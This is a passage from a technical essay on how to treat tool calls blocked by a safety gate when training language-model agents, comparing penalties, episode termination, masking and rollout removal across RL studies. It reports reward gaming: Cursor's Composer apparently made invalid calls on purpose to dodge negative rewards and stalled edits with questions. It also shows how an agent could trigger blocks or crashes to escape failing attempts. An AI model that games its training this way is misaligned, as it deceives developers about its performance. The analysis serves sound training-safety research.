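With the shield on, the four agents performed about equally well. The standard deviation of the difference between two such agents is about 13 wins, so the gap between 906 and 925 wins could be due to chance. With the shield off, the agent trained without a shield was clearly the best. The penalty closed less than half of the gap between that agent and the one that received no feedback.

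The researchers show collisions only as curves over training, but the drop in wins when the shield is removed gives a rough idea of their number. An agent with a strict shield never loses through a collision, so the drop is mostly due to crashes. The agent trained without a shield had 43 fewer wins when it played without one than with one. The agent trained with a shield but no feedback had 208 fewer, and the penalized agents had 143 and 184 fewer. These numbers appear to come from one trained policy per setting, and another training run might give different gaps.

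A more cautious agent, which earned most of its points by eating apples, showed the same pattern. When run without the shield, agents trained with no feedback, or with a permissive shield and a penalty, had not learned the safety rule. Training with a strict shield and a penalty reduced collisions significantly, but the agent trained without a shield still crashed less.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty is hard to learn from because it applies to actions that might lead to a crash several moves later, whereas an unshielded agent is punished for the move that causes the crash. A shielded snake also rarely gets into a position where it is about to crash, so it probably doesn't learn to escape from one. Once the shield is gone, a single mistake can put the snake in a position that it never saw in training.

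The drone experiments show that the penalty's size can determine how much an agent depends on the filter. This table gives simulated returns with and without the filter at test time.

| Training | Penalty weight | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter | 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| No filter | 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 |
| Filter | 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
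| Filter | 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter | 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter | 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The weights in the upper and lower rows are not comparable, because the upper ones multiply a violation and the lower ones multiply the squared size of a correction.

The agent with the highest return with the filter on was nearly useless without it. Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 lowered the return with the filter on by less than 2 per cent and made the agent able to fly without the filter. A designer who tuned the penalty using only the return with the filter on would have chosen the wrong weight for an agent that might one day fly without it.

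An agent can earn a high return after the filter is removed and still be unsafe. All the agents broke safety limits without the filter, although larger penalties reduced the number of violations. Agents trained without a filter earned more when tested without one than with one, because they could then follow the forbidden part of the path. With a weight of 10, the standard deviation of the return was 50 without the filter and 14 with it.

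Krasowski and colleagues kept the shield on throughout, so their result in favour of penalties says nothing about this case.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from comparing results with the shield on to results with it off. A penalty kept the grid-world robot from finding the best path, helped the hovering quadrotor, and failed to make the Snake agents safe without the shield. With the shield on, however, the penalized Snake agents did at least as well as the others, which is compatible with the quadrotor results. The quadrotor study did not run tests without the shield.

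The algorithm accounts for another part of the difference in results. Off-policy algorithms gained little from the penalty on the hovering task when replacement was random, and the two studies with the least encouraging results for penalties both used Q-learning. The drone that learned to fly without its filter was trained with PPO. However, the studies also differ in task and penalty, so comparing them can't establish that PPO was the reason.

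Penalty sizes are hard to compare because the rewards have different scales. In Snake, the penalty of 100 points equals the penalty for losing a game, and under a strict shield an agent received it even for choosing a corridor with a 2 per cent risk of collision. In the drone experiments, the penalty grew with the size of the correction. The researchers also tried other forms of penalty and found that this one worked best.

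A proportional penalty is smaller for proposals that are closer to being safe, so the agent can learn which way to adjust its actions. This helps with the action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues described, where many different unsafe proposals lead to the same result. A constant penalty is the same for a near miss and a reckless proposal. The proportional penalty may be one reason the drone learned enough to do without the filter, but no study has compared the two kinds of penalty after the filter is removed.

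A shield can also help or hinder exploration. It helps an agent find rewards by keeping it out of dead ends, as in the grid world with the patrolling adversary, and this improves training behind the shield. But Krasowski and colleagues note that an unshielded agent may sometimes learn more about how the environment works because it tries unsafe actions. This may have helped the unshielded Snake agent when it played alone.

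A simple constant penalty succeeded on two control tasks, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that other environments may need more careful tuning and that the method could fail altogether. The agent might exploit a flaw in the combined reward or learn to behave safely while ignoring the task.

### What does not carry over to language models

The finding most likely to carry over to language models is that on-policy training works less well when it credits the shield's actions to the agent, because this follows from how the update is calculated. An agent trained behind a gate may also depend on it, and tests with the gate on probably won't reveal this. Unlike a Snake agent, a language model can be given a written rule, so it may identify an action as forbidden without having been punished for it.

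Every shield above relies on a model of the environment that shows which actions are safe. Pranger and Könighofer point out that their tool can handle only small state spaces because it examines the states explicitly. In Snake, looking 20 steps ahead took less than a second on average, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. Nobody has a model of everything a shell command can do, so a gate for tool calls can let a harmful command through, and the fallback it chooses may be harmful too.

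A shield can be learned from mistakes, without a model. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) stored every catastrophic state-action pair in a table and barred the agent from repeating it. Several agents can share the table, so each learns from the others' mistakes. In a simple test environment, this produced fewer catastrophes and higher returns than ordinary PPO and several safe-RL methods.

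The method requires a discrete environment, few enough catastrophes to store, and a reliable signal that identifies each one. All three are doubtful for a language-model agent. The state includes the entire transcript, which almost never repeats exactly, so a table of past states would rarely match. A trained classifier could recognize similar cases, but as Shperberg and colleagues acknowledge, it could also block safe actions and let old mistakes recur. A reliable signal is also hard to get, because the action that made a catastrophe unavoidable may have come many steps earlier. For instance, an agent might write a password to a log file early in a task and upload the log much later.

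The small action spaces matter too, because a snake at a crossing has only a few corridors to choose from. The training system can therefore penalize every blocked one, including those the agent would not have chosen. A coding agent can write an unlimited number of forbidden commands, so the training system can penalize only the ones it writes. The proportional penalty is also hard to transfer to commands. It is easy to measure the distance between two thrust settings, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between a forbidden command and the nearest permitted one, and two commands that differ by a single character can have completely different effects.

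Finally, the drone receives a reward at every step and is penalized at the step where the filter corrected it, whereas GRPO spreads a penalty over the whole rollout. The penalty weights that worked for the drone therefore can't be used to decide how much to subtract for a blocked tool call. Even the finding that replacement with a penalty beats replacement alone would need to be retested with rewards assigned to whole rollouts.

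## Ending the episode at the blocked call

A training environment can also end the episode as soon as the gate blocks a call. The designer then doesn't have to set an explicit penalty, but the agent still loses any reward it would have received by continuing. The size of that loss depends on the task and on how the learning algorithm treats the ending.

### Termination and truncation

*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning environments, distinguishes two ways for an episode to end. Termination means the agent has reached a final state, after which there are no more rewards. Truncation means an arbitrary cutoff, usually a time limit, ended the episode while the agent could still have earned more. If a race terminates after a fixed number of laps, the agent should plan for exactly that number, but if the environment only truncates the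 race there, the agent should drive as though the race continued.

An algorithm with a critic expresses the difference in its value target, the number towards which it adjusts its estimate for a step:

y = r + γ(1 − d) V(s′)

r is the reward for the step, V(s′) is the critic's estimate for the next state, and d is 1 for a termination and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step with γ = 0.99, which makes the value of continuing forever 100, and the environment stops every episode after 1,000 steps. The target for the last step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 if the algorithm treats the stop as a truncation, but only 1 if it treats the stop as a termination. With termination, an agent that can't observe the elapsed time gets targets anywhere between 1 and 100 for states that look the same to it.

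In a grid world with two goals, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that Q-learning did not learn the best policy for unlimited time when it wrongly treated the time limit as a real ending. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements in simulated walking tasks when the algorithm kept its estimate of future reward at the time limit, especially in tasks where episodes often reach it.

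When an episode ends at a blocked call, the penalty for the call depends on whether the code marks the ending as termination or truncation. Suppose an agent has a 0.75 chance of success whether or not it makes the call, with no discounting. If the refusal terminates the episode, the target is 0 and the call's advantage is −0.75. If the refusal truncates the episode, the target is the critic's estimate, ideally 0.75, and the advantage is 0. That estimate is unreliable, because no rollout continues past a refusal and the critic never observes what follows one.

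GRPO and RLOO have no critic to estimate what a rollout that stops early would still have earned, so the rollout needs an actual reward. For coding and terminal tasks, *Maco-RL* tests whatever the agent has produced when a rollout exceeds its budget and gives 80 per cent of the usual reward. This is a rough substitute for truncation, since the agent gets credit for finished work but not for work it might still have done.

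### When the agent is better off stopping

Termination punishes the agent only if continuing is worth more than stopping. Suppose every tool call reduces the reward by 0.05, and an agent needs ten more calls for a 20 per cent chance of earning 1. The expected reward from continuing is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. A forbidden call that ends the episode reduces the reward by only 0.05, so the agent does better by 0.25 if it makes one. A reward of −1 for failure creates the same incentive if a terminated rollout scores 0.

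*Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) describes a reward scheme for a tool-using model that subtracts 0.1 for a well-formed call that fails and 0.2 for a malformed call. The model receives 0.2 for declaring that it has finished and loses 0.5 if it reaches the limit of five turns without doing so. If the model cannot solve the task and the parts of the reward add up, finishing immediately yields 0.2, while finishing after four well-formed calls that fail yields −0.2. A gate that ended the episode at the first call with a reward of 0 would give the model a higher total reward than finishing after four failed calls, but a lower one than finishing immediately.

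A designer can remove the incentive to end the episode early by keeping rewards positive. *SoloParkour* (2024), which trains a legged robot to cross obstacles, adds a bonus of 0.5 for every step the robot survives and raises any negative total to zero. A designer can also penalize the ending itself. *Agent World Model* (2026) ends a language-model rollout at the first format error with a reward of −1.

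### The hidden penalty

In the example with eight rollouts, suppose the environment ends each of the four rollouts with the forbidden download at that call, with a reward of 0. Only two of the eight rollouts now succeed, so the group mean falls from 0.625 to 0.25. Each of the four has an advantage of −0.25, and the net push on the call is

4 × (0 − 0.25) = −1.0

An explicit penalty of 0.75 would have produced the same push, since 0.5 − 2 × 0.75 = −1.0. The two match because three quarters of the rollouts with the call would have succeeded if they had not been terminated. The penalty from termination is hidden because it does not appear in the reward function.

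As before, k of the G rollouts contain the call and the others succeed at rate q₀, but q₁ is now the rate at which the k rollouts would have succeeded if allowed to continue. The hidden penalty is q₁, and the net push becomes

net push = −[k(G − k)/G] × q₀

The push is never positive, because q₁ is at least as large as the break-even penalty, q₁ − q₀. With four rollouts of each kind, the push varies as follows.

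| Task | Success with the call, if allowed to continue | Success without the call | Hidden penalty | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The running example | 75% | 50% | 0.75 | −1 |
| An easy task | 100% | 100% | 1 | −2 |
| A task that only rollouts with the call would solve | 25% | 0% | 0.25 | 0 |
| A task the agent cannot solve | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Termination therefore discourages the call most on easy tasks, where the agent has little reason to make it. On a task the agent cannot solve, it loses no reward by making the call, so termination does not discourage it. Termination also fails to discourage the call when every rollout in the group contains it, and the same is true of a whole-rollout penalty.

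This becomes a problem when the gate misses some calls. Suppose it blocks nine downloads in ten, and a download that gets through always leads to success. Rollouts that request the download then succeed 10 per cent of the time, so training makes the request more likely on any task that the agent otherwise solves less often than that. Subtracting 1 from the reward of each terminated rollout lowers the average reward for requesting the download from 0.1 to 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which removes the incentive.

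Termination also changes the credit for everything before the call. In three of the four terminated rollouts, the agent had probably understood the bug, but its reasoning now receives −0.25 instead of +0.375, and it never writes the code that would have fixed the bug. The credit for the two successful rollouts without the call rises from +0.375 to +0.75, so the update reinforces them more strongly.

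### Guarantees for an agent without its gate

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have long used termination because it is simple. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) argues that ending an episode when the agent violates a constraint shortens the horizon and reduces the number of policies to search. An ideal policy never violates the constraint, so on this view the agent does not need to learn what to do after a violation.

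Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, proved that an agent trained this way can remain safe after the gate is removed. Their method, SAILR, uses a backup policy, such as braking, and an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to an unsafe state. The gate intervenes if the proposed action is riskier than the backup by more than a threshold η. The backup policy then brings the real agent to safety, but the learning algorithm receives data in which the proposed action ended the episode with a reward of −1. The agent therefore never gets credit for actions that the gate chose, and can't learn to rely on being rescued.

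With a penalty of 1 and ordinary rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the trained policy has two guarantees when it runs without the gate:

lost reward ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε

risk ≤ backup risk + min(σ + η, 2γ)/(1 − γ) + ε

Lost reward is the shortfall relative to any comparison policy, such as the best safe one. P is the probability that the comparison policy would trigger the gate, and ε is how far training fell short of the best possible result in the modified task. Risk is the probability of becoming unsafe, backup risk is the gate's estimate of that probability for the backup policy at the start, and σ measures how far the gate's risk estimates fall short of being properly cautious. The discount factor gives early steps more weight in both P and the risk.

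The guarantees need several assumptions:

- The designer knows which states are unsafe, and an agent that enters one stays there and earns nothing.
- The gate's risk estimates are nearly consistent with how the environment behaves, or err on the side of caution.
- Wherever the gate blocks one action, it allows at least one other.

Because of the last condition, a small penalty can be enough. If some permitted action always exists and no ordinary reward is negative, the agent can earn at least 0 by taking only permitted actions, whereas a blocked action earns a negative reward and ends the episode. The best policy in the modified task therefore never attempts a blocked action, however small the penalty.

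Without that condition, even a large penalty can fail. Wagener and colleagues describe an agent that earns 1 for moving into a state where the gate blocks every action, and 0 for going elsewhere. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1, entering the blocked state is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the agent chooses it. A penalty of 10 would deter the agent here, but not if the blocked state came 22 steps later, because discounting would reduce the penalty to less than 1.

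A language-model agent can usually satisfy this condition, because it can almost always write a harmless command or declare itself finished. The condition on risk estimates is much harder to meet for shell commands. The bounds are also loose. With γ = 0.99, the total reward can be at most 100, and a 1 per cent chance that the best policy would trigger the gate allows a loss of 2. But Wagener and colleagues used a threshold of 0.08 for one version of their gate, which adds 8 to the bound on a probability. That bound is useless, since a probability can't exceed 1. The safety guarantee also rules nothing out unless training comes within 1 point of the best possible return.

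The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bounds alone. A simulated point robot earned reward for following a circle that extended outside its permitted region, and a two-legged "half-cheetah" earned reward for running while keeping one part of its body within a height range. Wagener and colleagues trained both robots using SAILR with PPO, then compared the results with those from constrained policy optimization and two related algorithms. The half-cheetah trained with SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than with the other algorithms, and its return without the gate was comparable to its return under constrained policy optimization.

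A gate for the half-cheetah that checked only one step ahead prevented every violation during training, but the agent was consistently unsafe once it ran without the gate. Wagener and colleagues think this gate sometimes left the agent with no permitted action. A gate that planned 16 steps ahead produced safe agents with any non-zero penalty they tried, while the one-step gate needed a relatively large one. With both gates, larger penalties made the final agent safer but lowered its return.

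In Wagener and colleagues' study, agents trained with termination did better without their gate than the Snake agents did without their shield. But the tasks and algorithms differ, and Wagener and colleagues did not test action replacement with ordinary credit.

### How large the cost of failure must be

When ordinary rewards can be negative, or failure follows some time after the mistake, the required penalty is larger. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, call a state viable if some course of action from it avoids failure forever. They proved that, under certain conditions, every penalty above a finite threshold makes the best policy stay in viable states and perform as well as any safe policy can. For tasks with discrete steps, the threshold is

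p* = [R_U (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min] / γ^T

R_U is the highest reward available once failure is inevitable, and T is the longest the agent can delay that failure. R_out is the highest reward for a step that leaves the viable states, R_in is the lowest reward for a step that stays in them, and V_min is the lowest value of any viable state under the best safe policy.

A negative V_min raises the required penalty, which is the general form of the incentive to stop early. Because of the division by γ^T, a later penalty must be larger. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 50 steps, this factor alone multiplies the required penalty by about 194. Massiani and colleagues conclude that it is better to penalize the earlier of two doomed states, and a gate that ends the episode at the call applies the penalty without delay.

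In one example, a robot on a shelf loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end and earns 1 point per second while falling off. For a shelf of length 1, a robot speed of 0.2, a one-second fall and a discounting time constant of one second, the formula for this continuous version gives a threshold of about 4.4. A three-second fall raises the threshold to about 39.

If the only reward is for success and success requires staying safe, any penalty above zero is enough. Outcome rewards for language-model agents meet these conditions when the gate catches every forbidden call, but not when a missed call can lead to success.

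The proof assumes deterministic environments, a limited delay before failure and exact values. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough with neural networks, where changing the value of an unsafe state also changes the values of safe ones. In theory a penalty can't be too large, but in practice a very large one can hinder exploration, so they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. They also show that penalties are unsuitable when the designer wants to allow a small risk. In their example, the ideal policy takes a risky action one time in ten. Only one penalty value makes that policy optimal, and at that value, always taking the risk and never taking it are just as good.

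### Ending only part of the reward

A softer method doesn't reset the environment after a violation, so the agent can continue and learn to recover. *CaT* (2024), short for "constraints as terminations", treats each violation as ending all future reward with a probability δ that increases with the violation's severity. *SoloParkour* uses a maximum probability of 1 for its hard constraints and raises the maximum for the others during training, so the robot can try agile movements early. According to *LoComposition* (2026), later work extended the approach to off-policy algorithms.

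A training system for language models could do something similar by multiplying the outcome reward by 1 − δ after a blocked call. In the running example, the net push would be 0.5 − 1.5δ, so the call would become less likely only if δ exceeded one third. This extrapolates from robotics, where violations have degrees of severity that are hard to assign to shell commands.

### Termination after three collapses

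*Maco-RL* provides the most detailed case from language models. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model on code repair, terminal work and office tasks together. Another language model helped grade the office tasks, and it was too lenient about calls that the parser could not read. At training step 93, one rollout received the full reward of 1.0 although the parser had rejected 90 calls in 144 turns. When a rollout scored above its group's average, training reinforced its malformed calls along with the rest. By step 95, the parser was rejecting calls in all 256 office-task rollouts in the data and in 94.3 per cent of the agent's turns.

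The developers made three successive repairs:

1. After the reward had collapsed by step 97, they went back to the model saved at step 70 and subtracted 0.1 for each format error. Performance deteriorated again at step 146.
2. They restarted from step 130 and cut the limits for office tasks from 150 turns to 50 and from 128,000 tokens to 64,000. Another collapse followed at step 187.
3. They restarted from step 170, kept the earlier changes and ended each rollout with zero reward at its first malformed call. Training remained stable until step 270.

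The last change may have worked because it prevented any rollout with a malformed call from earning a reward. Under the hidden penalty, a rollout with a few malformed calls could still outscore its group. But termination couldn't have corrected a model that already made malformed calls in every rollout, because all the rewards in a group would have been zero. Restarting from an earlier model probably mattered for this reason.

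Each repair began from a different saved model and included the previous changes, so this was not a controlled comparison, and the third result could depend on the combination. Training stayed stable for 100 steps with the third repair, while the previous two failed after 76 and 57 steps. The rule may not be enough by itself. In the next stage of training, a malformed office-task call also ended the interaction, with a deduction of 0.1. When the developers trained on one type of task at a time, the office-task reward still fell to zero by step 25, with widespread tool failures. Mixing all the task types in each update prevented this.

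The calls were also malformed, not unsafe. However, rollouts containing them could earn a high reward from the lenient grader, so this case is closer to a forbidden call in a successful rollout than most evidence about formatting is. A forbidden call could still be harder to eliminate if it helps the agent succeed whenever the gate fails to block it.

### What the agent doesn't learn

If training rollouts always end at a refused call, the agent never practises continuing after one, as it will have to when a gate refuses a call after deployment. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) provides an example involving temporary tool errors. A model trained without such errors failed 808 test cases. In 47 per cent of them, it made no further call and often told the user to try again later. In the rest, it called the wrong tool or used the wrong arguments, typically by repeating the failed call with a small change.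 Training with varied disturbances reduced the failures to 702, mainly because the model gave up less often. A safety refusal requires a different response from a temporary error, but the agent needs practice to learn that response too.

Ending the episode at a blocked call also yields much less data on long tasks. Suppose a gate blocks one call in a thousand, at random, and a full rollout takes 3,000 calls. Only about 5 per cent of rollouts reach the end, and the average rollout stops after roughly 950 calls, so the agent rarely practises the later parts of the task. In about two thirds of groups of eight, every rollout ends early with a reward of zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update.

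The gate will sometimes block a permitted command by mistake, and ending the episode then penalises the agent heavily. If the agent had a 95 per cent chance of success, the hidden penalty is 0.95, several times the explicit penalties in most language-model training. The penalty is largest when the agent is most likely to succeed, and if the gate repeatedly misjudges one kind of command, the agent learns to avoid it. *Agent World Model* has a similar problem with server errors, because it ends those rollouts with a reward of 0 even though the agent may have done nothing wrong. *Maco-RL* instead excludes infrastructure failures from training. A designer who suspects that the gate makes many mistakes could test the work done before the refusal and give partial reward, as *Maco-RL* does when coding tasks exceed their budget. But this also reduces the penalty for calls that the gate was right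 to refuse.

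## Leaving the blocked call out of the environment's response or the training data

A designer may want training to neither reward nor punish a blocked call. Developers call this dropping, but they use the word for four different practices. The harness can ignore the call and return nothing to the agent. The trainer can mask the call's tokens from the loss and keep the rest of the rollout. It can remove the whole rollout from the update but still count its reward in the group mean, or it can remove the rollout from both.

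In the eight-rollout example, four rollouts contain the blocked download. Three of those succeed, as do two of the other four. If the treatment of the blocked call doesn't change these outcomes, the four practices give the following results.

| Practice | Group mean | Net push on the call's tokens | Sum of advantages of the four rollouts without the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent no-op | 0.625 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
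| Masking the call's tokens | 0.625 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Removing the rollout from the update only | 0.625 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Removing the rollout from update and mean | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column matters because the probabilities of all the agent's options add up to one. If training makes the alternatives to the call less likely, the call becomes more likely even though training doesn't act directly on its tokens. For an agent that either requests the download or doesn't, each with probability one half, a sum of −0.5 on the alternative alone raises the call's probability half as fast as training on all eight rollouts.

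### Silence instead of a refusal

A silent no-op changes what the agent sees but not the training data. As with the no-op fallback, the agent may take an empty result for success, but an empty result can also mean that the gate refused the command or that the call got lost. The agent should continue if the call succeeded, look for another route if it was refused, and resend it if it was lost. But the agent sees only the returned text, so if that text is the same in all three cases, it can't tell which response is right.

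Suppose 95 of every 100 empty results follow a command that worked. An agent that always assumes success is right 95 times, so the outcome reward will generally reinforce that assumption. In the other five cases, the agent continues with the false belief that its command worked. It could check after every silent command, but each check uses a call. Training will reinforce checking only if the mistakes reduce the reward more than the checks do. The agent will then also check after permitted commands that return nothing, because it can't tell them apart from refused ones.

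An agent that decides the call got lost will repeat it, and the missing response does nothing to discourage this. Huang and Ontañón's game agents kept choosing invalid cells on nearly every step when there was no penalty for doing so. Repeating the call also increases the credit it receives. If each of the three successful agents sends the download twice, the net push on the call rises from +0.5 to 6 × 0.375 − 0.625 = +1.625.

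A language model may also write the missing output itself. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems by running code. To prevent invented results, it stopped generation after every complete block of code and always appended the interpreter's real output. A harness that returns nothing after a blocked call lacks this safeguard.

### Masking only the call

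Token masking changes only the update, so the agent can still receive an explicit refusal.

However, the agent often decides to make the call before writing it. If its reasoning includes a plan to download the latest version, the plan's tokens keep their advantages, which add up to +0.5 in the example. After writing the plan, the agent is almost certain to make the call, so masking the call changes little. The trainer can mask the whole turn, but the plan may come from an earlier turn.

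Masking also removes negative credit from the call. When the failed agent in the earlier variation requested the download five times, the net push on the call was −2 without the mask, and it is 0 with it. Masking therefore suits a call from which the agent should learn nothing, such as a permitted command that the gate blocked by mistake. The agent still learns from what it did after the refusal, which it can't do when the trainer removes the whole rollout.

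### Removing the whole rollout

Removing the four rollouts from both the update and the mean leaves two successes and two failures. Their mean is 0.5 and their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, so they sum to zero. In this group, the update then neither encourages nor discourages the call. It also discards the three rollouts in which the agent accepted a refusal and finished the task by a permitted route, which is the behaviour a safety designer most wants to reinforce.

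If the trainer removes the rollouts from the update only, the mean stays at 0.625. The remaining rollouts have advantages of 2 × 0.375 − 2 × 0.625 = −0.5 in total. With k, G, q₁ and q₀ as defined for the block penalty, the advantages of the rollouts without the call sum to

−[k(G − k)/G] × (q₁ − q₀)

This is equal and opposite to the push the call would have received without any treatment. So when the call tends to accompany success, the update discourages what the agent did in the rollouts without the call.

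Either kind of removal discards a lot of data on long tasks. In the earlier case of 3,000-call rollouts, only about 5 per cent of rollouts avoid a refusal, so about 94 per cent of groups of eight have fewer than two rollouts left, which is too few to compare.

### An exit from failing attempts

Removing rollouts that contain a blocked call also lets an agent that is about to fail avoid the negative update by triggering the gate. A failed rollout in the example has an advantage of −0.625 if the trainer keeps it, but no advantage value if the trainer removes it.

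A removed rollout can't reinforce the blocked call that got it removed, but training can still make that call more likely by making the alternatives less likely. Suppose half of the rollouts on a task begin with a good plan and succeed 80 per cent of the time, and the other half begin with a poor plan and succeed 20 per cent of the time. While blocked calls are rare, the baseline is 0.5. Among the rollouts that stay in the batch, continuing with a poor plan has an average advantage of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so it becomes less likely. The blocked call never receives a negative advantage, so it gains some of the lost probability. After a good plan, continuing has an average advantage of +0.3, so it becomes more likely and the blocked call becomes less likely. The agent therefore learns to make the blocked call when it expects to fail, as long as it can tell from its own text how well it is doing.

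If the agent eventually does this after every poor plan and then gives up, its successes fall from 50 to 40 in every 100 attempts. A developer who measures success only on the rollouts left in the batch would instead see the success rate rise from 50 to 80 per cent.

Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, derived a general form of this result for rollouts that hit a length limit. Call a rollout "kept" if the trainer doesn't remove it. Let V_kept be the average reward of kept rollouts and V_all the average over all rollouts. Removing rollouts from both the update and the baseline gives the expected update

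E[(R − V_kept) ∇ log π(τ) | kept] = ∇ E[R | kept]

Training therefore maximizes the average reward among kept rollouts, with no separate term for how often the agent produces one. If the trainer removes rollouts from the update but leaves them in the baseline, the expected update becomes

∇ E[R | kept] + (V_kept − V_all) ∇ log P(kept)

The derivation treats each response as a single action and assumes an accurate baseline. The extra term makes the agent more likely to stay in the batch when kept rollouts do better than average, so keeping the removed rollouts in the baseline discourages the agent from using blocked calls to leave failing attempts. However, it also encourages a blocked call that tends to occur in successful attempts. In the eight-rollout example, V_kept is 0.5 and V_all is 0.625, so the term makes the blocked call more likely.

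### Broken tool calls in Composer

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its commercial coding model, Composer, on sessions with real users, whose reactions are turned into rewards. At first, Cursor discarded examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

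Jackson and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and "deliberately" is their interpretation. Still, this is the behaviour one would expect from the arithmetic. Composer's calls were malformed rather than forbidden, but the exit works whatever the reason for the removal. A forbidden call might be a more reliable exit, because an agent that has learned which requests are always blocked can trigger a removal at any time.

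Composer also found a way to avoid bad rewards that didn't depend on data being removed. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until the developers changed the reward function. Counting blocked calls as failures may therefore lead an agent to avoid the task in some other way.

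### Failures the agent cannot cause

Removing a rollout is sound when the agent has no influence over whether it is removed. *Maco-RL* fully removes rollouts that fail because of infrastructure, such as when an environment doesn't start or a service breaks down. It records a reward of zero for these rollouts but leaves them out of both the baseline and the gradient. A group with fewer than two valid rollouts contributes nothing.

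Such failures are equally likely in good and bad attempts, so the kept rollouts have the same average reward as all rollouts would have had. P(kept) also doesn't depend on the model's weights, so the agent can't increase its reward by changing P(kept). Maximizing the reward of kept rollouts is therefore the same as maximizing the reward of all rollouts.

A crashed rollout must be left out of both the group mean and the update. Suppose a server crash hits one of the five rollouts that would have succeeded in a group of eight. If the trainer leaves it out of both, the mean of the other seven is 4/7, or about 0.571, and their advantages sum to zero. If the trainer counts the crash as a zero in the mean but leaves it out of the update, the mean is 0.5 and the seven advantages sum to +0.5, which reinforces everything in those rollouts slightly too much. If the trainer also includes the crashed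 rollout in the update, that rollout gets an advantage of −0.5 even though it would have succeeded without the crash.

*Maco-RL* keeps rollouts that exceed their time or token budget. In office tasks, they get a reward of zero and stay in both the baseline and the update, because an overrun may come from repeated tool calls or invalid output, which the agent controls. Rollouts with a safety refusal should also be kept, because the refusal results from what the agent wrote.

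Some crashes are harder to classify, because a coding agent can cause them by filling the disk, using up the memory or starting a process that hangs the sandbox. If the trainer removes those rollouts, the agent can again avoid a low reward by causing a crash. A crash rate that climbs during training while the infrastructure stays the same would be a reason to check what the agent did just before the crashes.

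### Rollouts that exceed the length limit

There is more evidence about removing responses that reach a length limit than about removing blocked calls. An agent can influence how long its response is, so by the same reasoning, removing the responses that reach the limit should weaken the pressure to finish within it.

*DAPO* (2025), a training method tested on a 32-billion-parameter model, masks the loss of every response that is cut off. Its developers had previously given these responses a negative reward, which could penalize sound reasoning for being long. Masking raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics exam, from 30 to 36 per cent. The developers later added a penalty that grows gradually from 0 to −1 over the last 4,096 tokens before a limit of 20,480, and the score rose from 38 to 41 per cent. They added their techniques one after another, so each gain may depend on the order.

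Other developers found that masking made responses longer. *UloRL* (2025) reports a rapid increase in output length, so its developers treated cut-off responses as wrong answers with a reward of 0. On a number puzzle, *VL Norm* (2025) found that masking produced the longest responses of the variants it compared, probably because masked responses are not penalized.

The best choice may depend on how tight the limit is. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), masking helped during a first stage of training with a limit of 8,000 tokens. In the last stage, with a limit of 32,000, penalizing worked better than masking, and the resulting model wrote more concisely and performed better, especially on programming. A likely reason is that a tight limit cuts off many good attempts, so hitting it is weak evidence of a bad one, whereas an attempt that is unfinished after 32,000 tokens has more often gone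 wrong.

Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds of removal by using PPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model on open-ended programming problems, with 512 rollouts per batch and a limit of 32,768 tokens. PPO's critic provides the baseline, so full removal meant excluding cut-off rollouts from both the critic's and the policy's training. With full removal, the reward among finished rollouts rose, but the share of rollouts that hit the limit approached 100 per cent and the overall reward stayed low. Their equation allows this outcome, in which the kept rollouts improve but become fewer as training continues.

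Removing cut-off rollouts from only the policy's update led to a higher overall reward and fewer rollouts that hit the limit. Training without any removal collapsed repeatedly, but two of three repeated runs with this method also collapsed. The method helped here because cut-off rollouts score badly. If a forbidden call appeared mostly in successful rollouts, the same method would push the agent in the opposite direction.

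### Void turns

Removing rollouts worked very well in one case, even though the agent's own text triggered the removal. Xue and colleagues removed every rollout that contained a void turn, meaning a response with neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Typical void turns were code fragments, repetitive text and responses that broke off early.

In their explanation, tool outputs can look quite unlike the model's pretraining text, and after reading them the model is more likely to write tokens to which it assigns very low probabilities. If a token's probability was 0.0001 when the model wrote it and is now 0.001, its ratio in the training update is 10. Standard clipping does not cap this ratio when the advantage is negative, so a few such tokens can produce a very large gradient and derail training.

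The table shows scores for a 7-billion-parameter model with different treatments. Some runs were unstable, so the scores for all treatments except removal are the best each reached within 1,000 gradient steps.

| Treatment | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Mask the least probable tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Mask the tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| End the rollout at a void turn but train on it | 26.1 | 77.3 |
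| Remove rollouts with a void turn from the update | 50.5 | 88.4 |

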